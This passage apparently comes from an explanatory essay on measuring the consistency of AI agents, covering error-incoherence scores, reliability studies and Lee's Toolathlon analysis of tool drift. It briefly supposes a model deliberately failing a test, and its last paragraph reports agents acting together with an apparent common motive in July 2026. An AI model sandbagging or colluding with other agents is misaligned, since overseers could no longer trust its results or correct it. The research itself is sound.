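where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A friend who reaches the airport on time by a different route every day has perfect outcome consistency and poor trajectory consistency.

An agent can produce consistent results without having a goal. If Kasparov wins 99 per cent of his games against a weak player and the randomised copy wins 1 per cent, both have an outcome consistency of 0.96. Kasparov differs from the copy in that random moves would rarely produce his result.

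Hägele and colleagues measured results on the multiple-choice questions (the option the model chose) and on SWE-bench (the tests its program passed). For the open-ended safety questions, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. These distances show how much the answers vary, but not whether they would all have the same effect.

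Even with a multiple-choice question, the score depends on how the observer describes the result. Suppose a model has the goal of failing a test and picks one of the three wrong options at random each time. Its answers vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.33 (the last row of the earlier table). If the observer records only whether each answer is right or wrong, the result is the same every time and the score is 0.

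Random errors can also produce a constant result. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip at every step, and each slip is pure chance. If the observer records only success or failure, error-incoherence again equals the success rate:

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

In the longest task, the agent fails almost every time and so looks almost perfectly consistent, although only noise causes the failures. An observer who checked where each run went wrong would see slips at different points.

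Deliberate randomness causes the opposite mistake, as it would with the goalkeeper's dives. Another commenter on RobertM's post made this point about mixed strategies. The same commenter uses language models for creative writing and would find one largely useless if it always wrote the same thing.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

People who use AI agents also have a practical reason to care about consistency, since an agent that completed a task yesterday may fail at it today. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that over 24 months of new releases, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well an agent copes with small changes to a task and how well its stated confidence predicts whether it will succeed.

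*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examines why the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involve ordinary software such as email, calendars and spreadsheets, and take about 20 rounds of tool use on average.

| What happened in the three runs | Pairs of model and task | Share |
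|---|---|---|
| All failed | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Some failed and some succeeded | 515 | 22.5% |
| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |

About 85 per cent of the failed runs belonged to pairs that failed all three times. If we record only success and failure, and correct for the small number of runs, error-incoherence is about 0.1. By that measure the failures are very consistent, but this does not mean that the models were pursuing the wrong goals. Many of the tasks were probably too hard for them, and they may have failed in a different way each time. Three runs are also too few to show that an agent can never do a task, since one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will fail all three about half the time.

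Lee studied the mixed pairs, where the model and the task stay the same and only chance differs between runs. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families, then scored how closely each run matched the list, from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task.

The difference between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail built up gradually. It was not significant halfway through and became significant only at the three-quarter mark. After one unusual choice of tool, the chance that the next would also be unusual rose from about 18 per cent to 41 per cent. This fits one explanation that Hägele and colleagues suggest for their own finding, that random variation accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it.

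Lee concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes the failures. The cause could also run the other way, because an agent already in trouble may try unusual tools to get out of it. That would explain why the gap appears so late. Lee accepts that only an experiment could rule out some other difference between the runs as the cause, and suggests steering some runs back to the usual tools partway through.

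If the explanation is right, developers could restart runs that are drifting. Lee estimates that if they restarted the one-third of runs that match the list least well three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. Nobody has tried this yet, and it could help only with tasks that the agent can sometimes do.

A different kind of failure occurred in July 2026, when many OpenAI agents acted together in a way nobody had anticipated and with an apparent common motive, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents that work together don't make errors independently, so running more copies of them doesn't average the errors out.
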